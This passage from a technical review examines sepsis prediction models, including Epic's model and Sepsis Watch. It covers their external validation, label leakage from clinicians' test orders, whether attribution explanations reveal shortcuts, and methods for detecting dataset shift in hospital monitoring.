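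Dutta and colleagues also checked whether the model was only detecting sepsis that doctors already suspected. Counting only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic order made little difference. Counting only those from before the first lactate order reduced the AUROC for Sepsis-3 to 0.75, although precision improved. They conclude that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. That conclusion seems too generous, since a doctor who orders a lactate test may well suspect sepsis already.

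### Sepsis Watch travels well

The strongest evidence that a sepsis model can work at a new hospital without retraining comes from Sepsis Watch, a recurrent network that Duke University trained on patients from 2014 and 2015 and has used in North Carolina since 2018. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments in Ohio from 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, and it was similar for Black and white patients.

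These results suggest that sepsis models can work outside the hospitals where they were developed. They are also better than the results for Epic's version 2 at Michigan or OHSU after local training. But the alerts were not clearly more accurate. At 60% sensitivity, their positive predictive value was 16% to 24%, compared with 13% to 26% for version 2 at the four health systems.

The test was also easier in some ways. Valan and colleagues used only the first 36 hours of emergency encounters. They defined sepsis as two SIRS signs, a blood culture order and a sign of organ damage, such as low blood pressure or raised lactate. Much of this definition consists of vital signs and laboratory results that the model also receives as inputs. Several of the researchers work at Duke, so this was not an outside test, unlike those of Epic's model at Tufts and in Houston.

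The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* shows how the choice of threshold would affect staff workload at the largest of the four departments. At the lowest threshold, the model caught 99% of sepsis cases but raised 147 alerts a day, of which 2% were correct. At a middle threshold, it caught 84% of cases and raised 29 alerts a day, of which 20% were correct. These counts already account for an eight-hour snooze after each alert.

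The text of the preprint gives a more optimistic figure of seven alerts a day at 60% sensitivity. This can't be right, because the department had 4,639 sepsis cases in two years, or 6.3 a day. Catching 60% of them means 3.8 correct alerts a day, and if 24% of alerts are correct, there must be about 16 in total. A manager who planned for seven would need more than twice the staff time they had planned.

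### What staff saw

None of these validations tested an explanation, and most barely describe what an alert looked like. In Houston, version 1 interrupted doctors and nurses with a pop-up when they opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more. Ostermayer and colleagues don't mention the pop-up showing any reasons for the score. In 2021 Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. An analyst with the regression's weights could break down a score, but that doesn't mean a nurse would see the breakdown.

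Staff at Tufts and Mass General Brigham saw no scores during the studies of version 2. The alerts were live at the four systems in the larger study, but Wong and colleagues don't mention the display showing reasons for an alert. They recommend team huddles and checks by bedside nurses to sort true alerts from false ones.

The Ohio test of Sepsis Watch used old records, so no clinicians used the system during it. The researchers supply a "Model Facts" sheet but no reasons for individual alerts. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's introduction in Duke's emergency department and lists among the study's limitations that it provides no insight into the predictors of sepsis.

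The accuracy figures measure how well the scores performed, but not whether giving reasons for the alerts would have helped anyone sort them. Reasons might have exposed one false alarm that MedCity News reported, in which the Epic tool flagged a patient with a rapidly progressing lung disease because he was short of breath and his heart was beating fast.

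## Can explanations reveal that a model relies on a shortcut?

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as inputs. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had started treating the sepsis that the model was supposed to predict. This is label leakage, a shortcut in which the inputs contain the clinician's response to the diagnosis. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives an example from intensive care, in which a model predicts death once staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. That prediction will usually be right but too late to be useful.

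### Scoring the model before treatment began

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested version 1 on 77,582 adult hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay up to a cutoff, then repeated this with earlier cutoffs. The earliest cutoff was the first sign of treatment, meaning an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

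| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The last two columns use Michigan's alert threshold of 6. Before any sign of treatment, 5% of alerts were correct, about the same as if the hospital had chosen patients at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, one of the four orders came before the patient met the criteria, so staff had usually started to act by then.

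Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole fall in the AUROC of Epic's model from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis earlier is harder for any model because there is less data. The method may also have lowered both AUROCs. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay without sepsis lasted 86 hours, so patients without sepsis may have had far more time to reach a high score. The larger fall for Epic's model, 0.15 compared with 0.09, is stronger evidence of leakage than the fall alone.

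Removing antibiotics from the inputs might not have solved the problem. The AUROC was 0.55 using scores from before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) and 0.49 using scores from before the first diagnostic order (a culture or lactate test). Diagnostic orders tended to come first, which makes the second task harder, but the result is also consistent with the model relying on doctors' suspicions, as reflected in the tests they ordered.

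The same check can also show that a model does not rely on a shortcut. As the previous section described, version 2 lost very little accuracy when Wong and colleagues moved the cutoff to the first order. Its correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the hospital system. One possible reason Wong and colleagues give for version 1's poor results is that it used antibiotics as inputs.

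Kamran and colleagues found the problem using the times of scores and orders. They didn't need to explain any individual score.

### What an attribution would have shown

Version 1 is a regression, so its attributions can be exact. Suppose an antibiotic order has a weight of 0.9, and the rest of a patient's record gives a total z of −3.0. The order raises z to −2.1 and the risk from 4.7% to 10.9%. Its attribution relative to a patient with no order is +0.9, which would probably put it near the top of the list. A nurse who saw it there would know that a doctor had already acted. An analyst could have counted how many correct alerts had an antibiotic order at the top, and a high count would have been a strong hint of label leakage.

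But a reviewer would have had to recognize the problem. Antibiotics are the standard treatment for sepsis, so a reviewer who checked only whether the top inputs were clinically relevant would have approved them. A reviewer who knew that antibiotics were a problematic input could have objected after seeing which inputs the model used, without any attributions.

A lactate value at the top of the list is harder to question because high lactate is a real danger sign, but the model may be responding to the fact that somebody ordered the test. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined how well laboratory test orders predicted three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals, including outpatients and emergency patients. For 233 of 272 common tests, having an order on record was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For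 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

White cell counts show how large the effect can be. Among patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Many of the patients tested at 4 am were already in hospital, but Agniel and colleagues found that this explained only some of the difference. The effect may be weaker in intensive care, where staff do many tests on a fixed schedule.

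In *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023) trained models to detect sepsis in emergency department patients. In the training group, 51% of patients without sepsis never had a lactate test, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A rule that flagged everyone with a lactate test, whatever the result, would therefore have a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 51%. Its AUROC would be the average of the two, 0.75. The researchers' own model, which used age, sex and triage vital signs, scored 0.78 on the same patients. They had added patients with low blood pressure who received antibiotics, so the figures would differ in an ordinary emergency department.

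A model can predict patients' outcomes well from staff behaviour and basic admission data. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained networks on 42.9 million admissions using only demographics, information available at admission and the first day's charges. Without vital signs or laboratory results, the networks predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record.

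As in the earlier example of the two lactate models, a display that combines the order and the result under one name hides this shortcut when the result is high. A reviewer who examines only correct alerts will mostly see patients with high results, so they will usually miss the shortcut.

A missing test can mislead staff in the other direction. Prasad and colleagues quote the developers of another emergency department model, who replaced missing values with −9,999 because this improved performance. The model then treats a patient with no lactate test as having an impossibly low lactate. If that lowers the score, an attribution might show "lactate: −0.2", which a doctor could read as a reassuring result even though the test was never done. Prasad and colleagues call this danger an "awareness deadlock": the doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no test, the software reports a low risk because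 there is no test, and the doctor sees even less reason to order one.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Researchers can test whether explanations expose shortcuts by planting one in a model's training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For a network that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used its shortcut, they added it to images from other categories and checked that more than 85% of the predictions switched to the category paired with the shortcut in training.

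They then compared attribution maps on a similarity scale, where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for integrated gradients and the hospital tag on the hand X-rays:

- **The reviewer knows about the tag and looks at tagged images.** The network's map had a similarity of 0.67 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, so a reviewer could confirm the suspicion.
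- **The network doesn't use the tag.** Its maps of tagged images still had a similarity of 0.46 to the ideal map. A reviewer could wrongly conclude that this network relied on the tag.
- **The reviewer doesn't know about the tag and sees only untagged images.** Maps from the faulty network and a sound one had a similarity of only 0.35. But a reviewer normally has one network and nothing to compare it with, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag that isn't there.

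None of the attribution methods reliably revealed that the model relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Hospital ordering habits seem more like the blur than the tag, because they affect the whole record rather than leaving a single suspicious mark.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model. Half of the groups received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers for the faulty model.

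| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but no group clearly rejected the faulty model. Only the TCAV group clearly rejected it when warned. TCAV measures how much a network relies on a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes, so the user must already suspect that the concept matters.

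By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect shortcuts that users don't know about. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their own findings apply to time series.

Some later experiments did use time series. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a spike to the first time point of every training example in one of two classes, but not to the test data. On one dataset of hand movements, this reduced a network's accuracy from 90% to 49%. Of the 40 public datasets they tried, 24 showed a clear effect.

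Their detection method looks for a single time point with an unusually large influence. For each class c and time t, it averages the gradient of the model's error over the training examples in that class and ignores the sign of the average, which gives δ(t, c). The score is

SAG(c) = max δ(t, c) / Σ δ(t, c)

where the maximum and the sum run over all time points. If 100 time points had equal influence, the score would be 0.01. Ibarra and colleagues treated anything above 0.15 as a shortcut. This identified the affected class in 19 of the 24 datasets, including two of the three sets of electrocardiograms, and raised no false alarms on models trained without the spike. In four datasets, it also flagged the class that had no spike.

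This result is more encouraging than the image experiments because no reviewer had to suspect the spike in advance. But the method assumes that a shortcut occupies one time point, while a pattern of extra blood tests may extend over many hours. It might also wrongly flag a model that relies mainly on a patient's latest readings for good reason. The method raised no false alarms, but the highest score from a model trained without the spike was 0.146, just below the threshold, so it may raise some on new data.

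*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) grouped the sounds highlighted by temporal explanations into named concepts. The researchers planted five false correlations, and the models learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four, reported the other, which was wind, as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. Most people can recognise a recording of wind much more easily than an unusual pattern of laboratory orders.

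### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a readable model exposing a fault. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data learned that asthma lowered the risk of death.

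Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. If hospitals had used a model that relied on this pattern to decide who could go home, these patients would have been denied the care that had kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but they couldn't tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

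Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. They used an additive model:

z = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs. A person can inspect every curve and redraw or delete any that look dangerous. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy. The asthma effect appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

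The curves also exposed a shortcut based on whether doctors had ordered a test. The dataset used 0 for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, was unmeasured or assumed normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, which suggested that doctors tended not to order the test for people who looked healthy. A reader can see how the model treats the "not measured" value by looking at the whole curve, whereas an attribution for one patient shows only a single point on it.

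Accuracy tests would probably have missed the asthma rule, because it correctly described what happened to patients in the data. People noticed it because it contradicted what doctors knew about asthma. An attribution for a patient with asthma could also have revealed the rule, provided it showed whether asthma raised or lowered the predicted risk. A mask or FIT score would only have marked asthma as important, which any doctor would expect. Reading every curve is practical with 46 inputs, but much less so with the 1,824 cells of a two-day ICU stay.

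### How the other checks compare

Developers can remove a suspicious input, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) instead added inputs that leaked the diagnosis because they formed part of the definition of kidney disease. Accuracy rose from between 92.5% and 97.5% to between 98.75% and 100%, and every AUROC with the added inputs was 1.00. A perfect score is a reason to suspect leakage, but leakage in sepsis models is rarely so obvious.

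Removing one input may leave the same information elsewhere in the record. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a worried clinician may also measure vital signs more often, so deleting the orders isn't enough. Prasad and colleagues' model avoids most of this problem by using only information that staff collect from nearly everyone at triage. On held-out patients, it had an AUROC of 0.77, or 0.83 with three yes/no questions added. These figures are lower than those of many published sepsis models, but the model can produce a score before anyone has ordered a test.

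Time-restricted scoring, the method Kamran and colleagues used, lets a developer test for a shortcut without guessing which input is at fault, but it requires a record of when staff first suspected sepsis. The time of an order is only a rough guide, because a doctor may have been worried for an hour before placing it. Yang and colleagues warn that an earlier cutoff changes which patients and hours are included, so the drop in AUROC doesn't measure how much the model relied on clinicians' judgement.

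Yang and colleagues propose a more demanding test. Clinicians would review records hour by hour, seeing only what was available at the time, and judge whether a patient's decline was already recognisable. Researchers would then check whether the model's alert came after that point but before the first order. This could show that a model had detected something staff had missed. The test would take a lot of clinicians' time, and the paper does not report trying it on patient data.

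Testing a model on new patients can reveal a shortcut if the shortcut doesn't work for them. *AI-powered skin spectral imaging enables instant sepsis diagnosis and outcome prediction* describes a model its researchers had earlier trained to distinguish sepsis patients from healthy volunteers and surgical patients from skin images, with an AUROC of 0.91. On a new, more carefully designed set of ICU patients, the AUROC fell to 0.73. The researchers suspected differences in age, other illnesses, treatment and camera equipment, but the drop alone couldn't show which was responsible.

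Good performance at another hospital is weaker evidence against a shortcut if the same shortcut works there too. Doctors in many hospitals order lactate tests when they suspect sepsis, and Medicare's SEP-1 measure encourages US hospitals to act early. A model that relies on those orders could therefore perform well at all of these hospitals and still fail to warn anyone in time.

The table shows how each check would probably deal with the three examples.

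| Check | Antibiotic orders as an input | Lactate orders mistaken for lactate results | Asthma lowers risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Visible, if the reader objects | Usually hidden | Visible, if it shows direction |
| Removing the input | Shows how much accuracy depends on it | Works only if all traces of the order go too | Makes the rule look useful |
| Scoring before the first order | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
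| Testing at another hospital | Detects it only if prescribing differs | Detects it only if testing habits differ | Detects it only if asthma care differs |

Attributions are therefore most useful for suggesting what to investigate, and the other checks for finding out how much it matters. In published research, explanations are much more common than tests on outside data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death and other outcomes in adult ICU patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 included some form of explanation, 27 reported testing on outside data, and three reported a prospective evaluation. The reviewers judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of problems in the analysis.

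## Can explanations detect dataset shift?

Attributions can show that a model is receiving different data and which changes affect its scores. They can't show that patients with the same data now face a different risk, because the software calculates attributions without using patient outcomes. A hospital has to compare the model's predictions with outcomes to detect that kind of change.

### Three kinds of shift

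A hospital's records contain inputs x, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and an outcome y, such as sepsis. Dataset shift is a change in their joint distribution, P(x, y). Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, distinguish three sources of it:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(x). In the MIMIC-IV records, the hospital switched to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes, with 68,000 codes instead of 13,000. Models that predicted death in hospital from these codes did worse across the switch, even though the researchers had grouped both editions into broad chapters.
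- Prior probability shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(y). Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, describe one at Southampton General Hospital in England. When the COVID-19 pandemic began, people with minor injuries stayed away from the emergency department, and the share of its patients who needed admission jumped.
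- Concept shift is a change in the outcome for patients with the same inputs, P(y | x). *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine, which would greatly overestimate the risk of death after vaccination. The paper files this under changes in the data, but if the model doesn't know who is vaccinated, it is a concept shift.

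These often happen together, and the pandemic probably caused all three.

### The alert surge of spring 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused Epic's sepsis alerts after nurses reported getting too many. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts across whole hospitals in four health systems, at most one per patient per day. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

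Part of that rise came from having fewer patients in hospital after elective surgery was cancelled. If none of the 3,525 absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share to 14%. But it can't explain the 43% rise in the number of alerts.

The study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy. Many of the remaining patients were very ill, so the extra alerts may have been as accurate as the earlier ones, and it's unclear from the counts whether a concept shift occurred. A hospital could still have noticed the surge from the counts, without any explanation method. Attributions might then have helped investigate it, for example by showing that fast breathing triggered most of the new alerts.

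### From Boston to Berlin

Shift also occurs when a hospital uses a model trained elsewhere. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a temporal convolutional network on MIMIC-IV data from Boston to predict, every hour, whether sepsis would begin within six hours (*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, 2026). They applied it unchanged to BerlinICU, a dataset of 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital between 2012 and 2021. The AUROC was 0.84 on held-out Boston patients and 0.67 in Berlin. At a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis cases, a patient without sepsis set off a false alarm every four hours on average in Boston and about every 1.8 hours in Berlin.

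The Berlin patients were clearly different from the Boston patients. In Berlin, 43% received drugs to support their blood pressure and 10.3% had sepsis, compared with 13% and 5.6% in Boston. The model also received a flag for each missing measurement, so it may have learned Boston's testing habits.

However, the definition of sepsis changed too. The Berlin data contained no culture results, so Do and colleagues inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics. Only 74% of the Boston sepsis patients had received antibiotics for that long. Some of the fall from 0.84 to 0.67 may therefore come from how the researchers labelled patients rather than from moving the model.

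They didn't test any explanations. Comparing attributions between the two cities could have shown which inputs, including the missing-value flags, pushed the Berlin scores up or down. It would not have revealed the change of definition, because attributions don't depend on the labels of the patients being scored.

Training on local data can recover some of the lost accuracy. In the review by Singla and colleagues, an international intensive care model's AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.761 at new hospitals and rose to 0.807 after local tuning. But Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version at four health systems and found that local training doesn't remove the differences between hospitals.

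### Attributions week by week

A hospital can monitor a model with attributions by calculating them for every prediction, summarising them each week, and comparing the summary with one from a period when the model worked well. Duckworth and colleagues tried this in Southampton on a boosted-tree model that predicted at triage whether an emergency patient would be admitted. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 on 37,367 visits before the first national lockdown to 0.826 on the 4,726 visits in the weeks after it began.

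Duckworth and colleagues divided each input's absolute SHAP value by the patient's total to get its share of the explanation. As the pandemic began, the shares of breathing rate, means of arrival and a detailed triage category rose, while those of the recorded complaint and the number of other illnesses fell. In March 2020 patients' behaviour had already changed but the weekly AUROC had not clearly fallen, so the researchers suggest that changes in attributions could prompt retraining before accuracy falls.

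That is plausible, but the study didn't set an alarm level or measure how often an alarm would go off in an ordinary week. Breathing rate's share had also risen in December 2019, perhaps because of flu, and it is hard to tell a seasonal change from a lasting one with 13 months of data. A simple count of walk-in patients would have shown the change in how patients arrived.

The shares are also hard to interpret. Breathing rate's share may have risen because patients were breathing faster, or because staff recorded vital signs for more of them. An input's share can also rise merely because another input's attribution falls, and if every attribution doubles, the shares stay the same.

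### Explanation shift

A weekly average can miss changes in the full distribution. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) trained a second model to predict whether a set of attributions came from the old data or the new. An AUROC of about 0.5 means the model can't distinguish them, but if it is well above 0.5, the model's weights show which attributions changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses the same approach with LIME as well as SHAP.

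Mougan and colleagues used artificial data to show what the method adds:

- They trained a model to predict the product of two inputs, then made the inputs slightly correlated. Tests on each input separately found nothing (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the attributions had clearly changed. In a hospital, the equivalent would be fever and a fast pulse occurring together more often, with neither becoming more common.
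- They shifted an input that had no effect on the outcome. A test on that input raised an alarm, but the attributions and predictions did not change.
- They raised one input and lowered another by the same amount, in a model that adds the two. The distribution of predictions stayed the same, but the attributions changed.

For their test on real data, they used US census records and a model trained on California data to predict long commutes. They found the largest shift in Puerto Rico, mostly because of citizenship status. They had no hospital data.

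In their comparison, a second model trained on the raw inputs also detected the correlation. Attributions had the advantage of ignoring the irrelevant input and correctly identifying which inputs had caused the shift. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect concept shift or predict how much accuracy a model has lost.

### Why a doubled risk leaves no trace

A linear model shows where this limit comes from. Suppose lactate has a weight of 0.5 and a reference value of 1.5, so that its attribution is

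φ = 0.5 × (lactate − 1.5)

If the mean lactate rises from 2.0 to 2.6, the mean attribution rises from 0.25 to 0.55. Monitoring the attributions would detect this shift, but so would a chart of the lactate results, because the attribution is the lactate value on another scale.

Now suppose the lactate results stay the same, but the risk of sepsis at every lactate level doubles, perhaps because a resistant infection is spreading through the unit. The mean attribution is still 0.25, and so is the attribution for every patient with a lactate of 2.0, because the formula uses only a weight, a measured value and a reference, none of which depends on who developed sepsis.

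The same holds for non-linear models. With a fixed model and a fixed reference, an attribution depends only on the patient's inputs, apart from random error if the software uses sampling. If the distribution of inputs doesn't change, the distribution of attributions can't change either, even if patients' outcomes do. A sufficiently sensitive test on the inputs would therefore detect any shift that attributions can detect.

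A change in the prevalence of sepsis can shift attributions slightly, because patients with sepsis have different inputs. Suppose their lactate averages 4.0 and everyone else's averages 1.94. If the share of patients with sepsis doubles from 3% to 6%, the mean lactate rises from 2.00 to 2.06 and the mean attribution rises by only 0.03. A monitoring team could easily mistake that for noise.

The way attributions are summarised can hide even a large change in the inputs. If the software resets the reference every month to that month's average patient, the mean attribution in this model is always zero. Ignoring the signs, as Duckworth and colleagues did, can also hide a change. If a patient's lactate rises from 1.2 to 1.8, its attribution goes from −0.15 to +0.15, and the two values look identical without their signs.

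### Attributions as a filter

Even if attributions can't find anything new, they can help a team decide which changes in the inputs to investigate. Cohen and colleagues gave their sepsis models 113 inputs. A hospital that tested each of them every week at the usual 5% significance level would expect five or six false alarms a week. Testing 113 attributions would have the same problem, but the team could also use them to rank the changes by their effect on the score. If a model's risk score stops rising once lactate reaches 4 mmol/L, a rise from 5 to 6 changes the input but not the attribution.

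In *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models*, Leung, Duckworth and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on people with type 1 diabetes who wore glucose sensors outside hospital. A boosted-tree model predicted whether their blood glucose would fall below 70 mg/dL within an hour. The researchers looked at people who had worn their sensors less and also simulated faults in the readings.

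The attributions were useful in two cases. When people wore their sensors less, the inputs changed a lot, but the latest reading and its rate of change kept their importance. Accuracy fell clearly only at the lowest level of use, so a test on the inputs alone would have raised needless alarms. When the researchers added random noise to the readings, accuracy fell and features that measured swings in the rate of change became more important, which pointed to the cause.

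The attributions were much less useful when the researchers added 20 mg/dL to every reading. Somebody whose true glucose is 75 then appears to have a safer 95, and the model missed many more dangerous lows. The AUROC didn't fall noticeably, and the attributions showed no obvious trend apart from a rise in one feature, the fraction of the past week spent at low glucose. Comparing the inputs directly did reveal the change.

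Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report similar failures on non-medical data, mostly after adding noise. On one artificial dataset, a random forest's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, but its five most important features and their order did not change. On criminal justice records, the false positive rate for one group of defendants rose from 38% to 70%, but the attributions remained largely stable.

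These results count less against explanations than they seem to, because Zafar and colleagues compared only the ranking of the top features. In the linear example, lactate's mean attribution could rise from 0.25 to 0.55 and lactate would still rank first. Zafar and colleagues propose combining attributions with three other signals. The combined system raised an alert in every experiment, but every experiment changed the data, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

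The two papers also use different names for the same kind of fault. Zafar and colleagues call added noise "covariate drift". Leung and colleagues call it "concept drift", because the recorded inputs change while the true outcomes stay the same. Both are correct because the distribution of readings changes and so does what each reading means. A faulty sensor therefore causes a kind of concept shift that a hospital can sometimes detect without outcome data, but only because the inputs also change.

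### Attributing the error instead

If a hospital knows the outcomes, it can attribute the model's error instead of its score, and this can reveal concept shift. Take a group of patients with the same high lactate. The model gives them a risk p of 20%, and would give them a risk r of 5% if it didn't know their lactate. If a share q of them actually develop sepsis, lactate's contribution to the average squared error is

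(p − q)² − (r − q)²

When q is 20%, this value is −0.0225, so knowing the lactate makes the predictions more accurate. If a change in care reduces q to 5%, this value becomes +0.0225, and knowing the lactate makes the predictions less accurate. The inputs and the ordinary attributions are the same in both cases.

The result can still mislead. If the risk doubles to 40%, the model predicts only half of these patients' true risk. Lactate's contribution becomes −0.0825, a change that is easy to detect but looks like an improvement, because predicting 20% instead of 5% now reduces the error by more than before. Comparing the predicted 20% with the observed 40% is simpler and shows the problem clearly, so attributing the error is most useful afterwards, for finding out which input is responsible.

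### Testing the data without explanations

Two-sample tests check whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same distribution. Hospitals can apply them to a model's inputs or scores without needing outcomes or attributions.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes input monitoring at Clalit, an Israeli health organisation. In mid-2023, the system detected a change in lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test for tissue damage that was an input to a model predicting hospital admission. Staff traced the change to a new test kit that laboratories had adopted in March. In a simulation of the following 18 months, the fault changed the absolute risk by more than 0.1% for nearly a tenth of patients, and by more than 1% for about one in a hundred. Attributions would probably have ranked this change low. That would have been reasonable for this model, but the same kit could have done more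 harm to a model that relied heavily on the test.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked for shift in a model's outputs instead. Their LSTM predicted death within two weeks for patients on general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared several detectors on artificial shifts and chose one that compares the distributions of the model's outputs. It flagged changes in the number of D-dimer and BNP tests (blood tests used to look for clots and heart failure, respectively) performed at one hospital. These changes coincided with a 0.12 fall in AUROC for patients with respiratory disease.

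The detector found no shift when the researchers treated the pandemic as a single period, but it found one in April 2020 when they used a moving 14-day window. A hospital that compares whole years could therefore miss a short crisis. A test on scores also can't identify which input changed. Attributions could identify it, although Subasri and colleagues don't report trying them.

Scores, like attributions, depend only on the inputs, so these tests cannot detect concept shift either. Fernández-Narro and colleagues report finding concept shift in MIMIC-IV with a method they call unsupervised, but they first separated the patients who died from those who survived, which requires outcomes.

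### Which measure of performance?

Even a hospital that tracks outcomes can miss a concept shift if it watches only the AUROC. If every patient's risk doubles, the model still ranks patients in the same order, and for a rare condition the AUROC barely changes. Checking the model's calibration would reveal the problem.

In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency visits to a hospital in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on 455,496 visits over the next six years. The model's ranking of patients did not worsen, with an AUROC of 0.860 at the start and an average of 0.875 afterwards, but its calibration did. The average calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047, and the error in the predicted number of beds needed each day rose from almost zero to 7.4. Retraining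 every six months reduced the bed error to 4.0.

Other measures can even improve during a shift. In Southampton, average precision rose during the pandemic because more patients needed admission, although the model had become worse at distinguishing them from those who did not.

A hospital has to decide which of these signals to use, whether it monitors a model by choice or because a regulator requires it after clearance.

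| What the hospital monitors | Needs outcomes? | Concept shift with unchanged inputs | Change in an input the model ignores | Identifies the input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input | No | Misses it | Raises an alarm | Yes |
| Scores or number of alerts | No | Misses it | No alarm | No |
| Attributions | No | Misses it | No alarm | Yes |
| AUROC | Yes | Detects it if the ranking suffers | No alarm | No |
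| Calibration | Yes | Usually detects it | No alarm | No |
| Attributed error | Yes | Usually detects it | No alarm | Yes |

### Late outcomes and treated patients

The usual argument for monitoring a model without outcomes is that outcomes arrive too late. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months. The argument is weaker for sepsis, because even the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which requires four days of antibiotics, can be applied within about a week.

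The small number of sepsis cases is a bigger problem. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month, of whom 3% have sepsis, sees 30 cases. If the model catches 24 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A real fall to 70% could go unnoticed for months. Attributions are available immediately for all 1,000 patients, so they could give an earlier warning if the inputs have changed.

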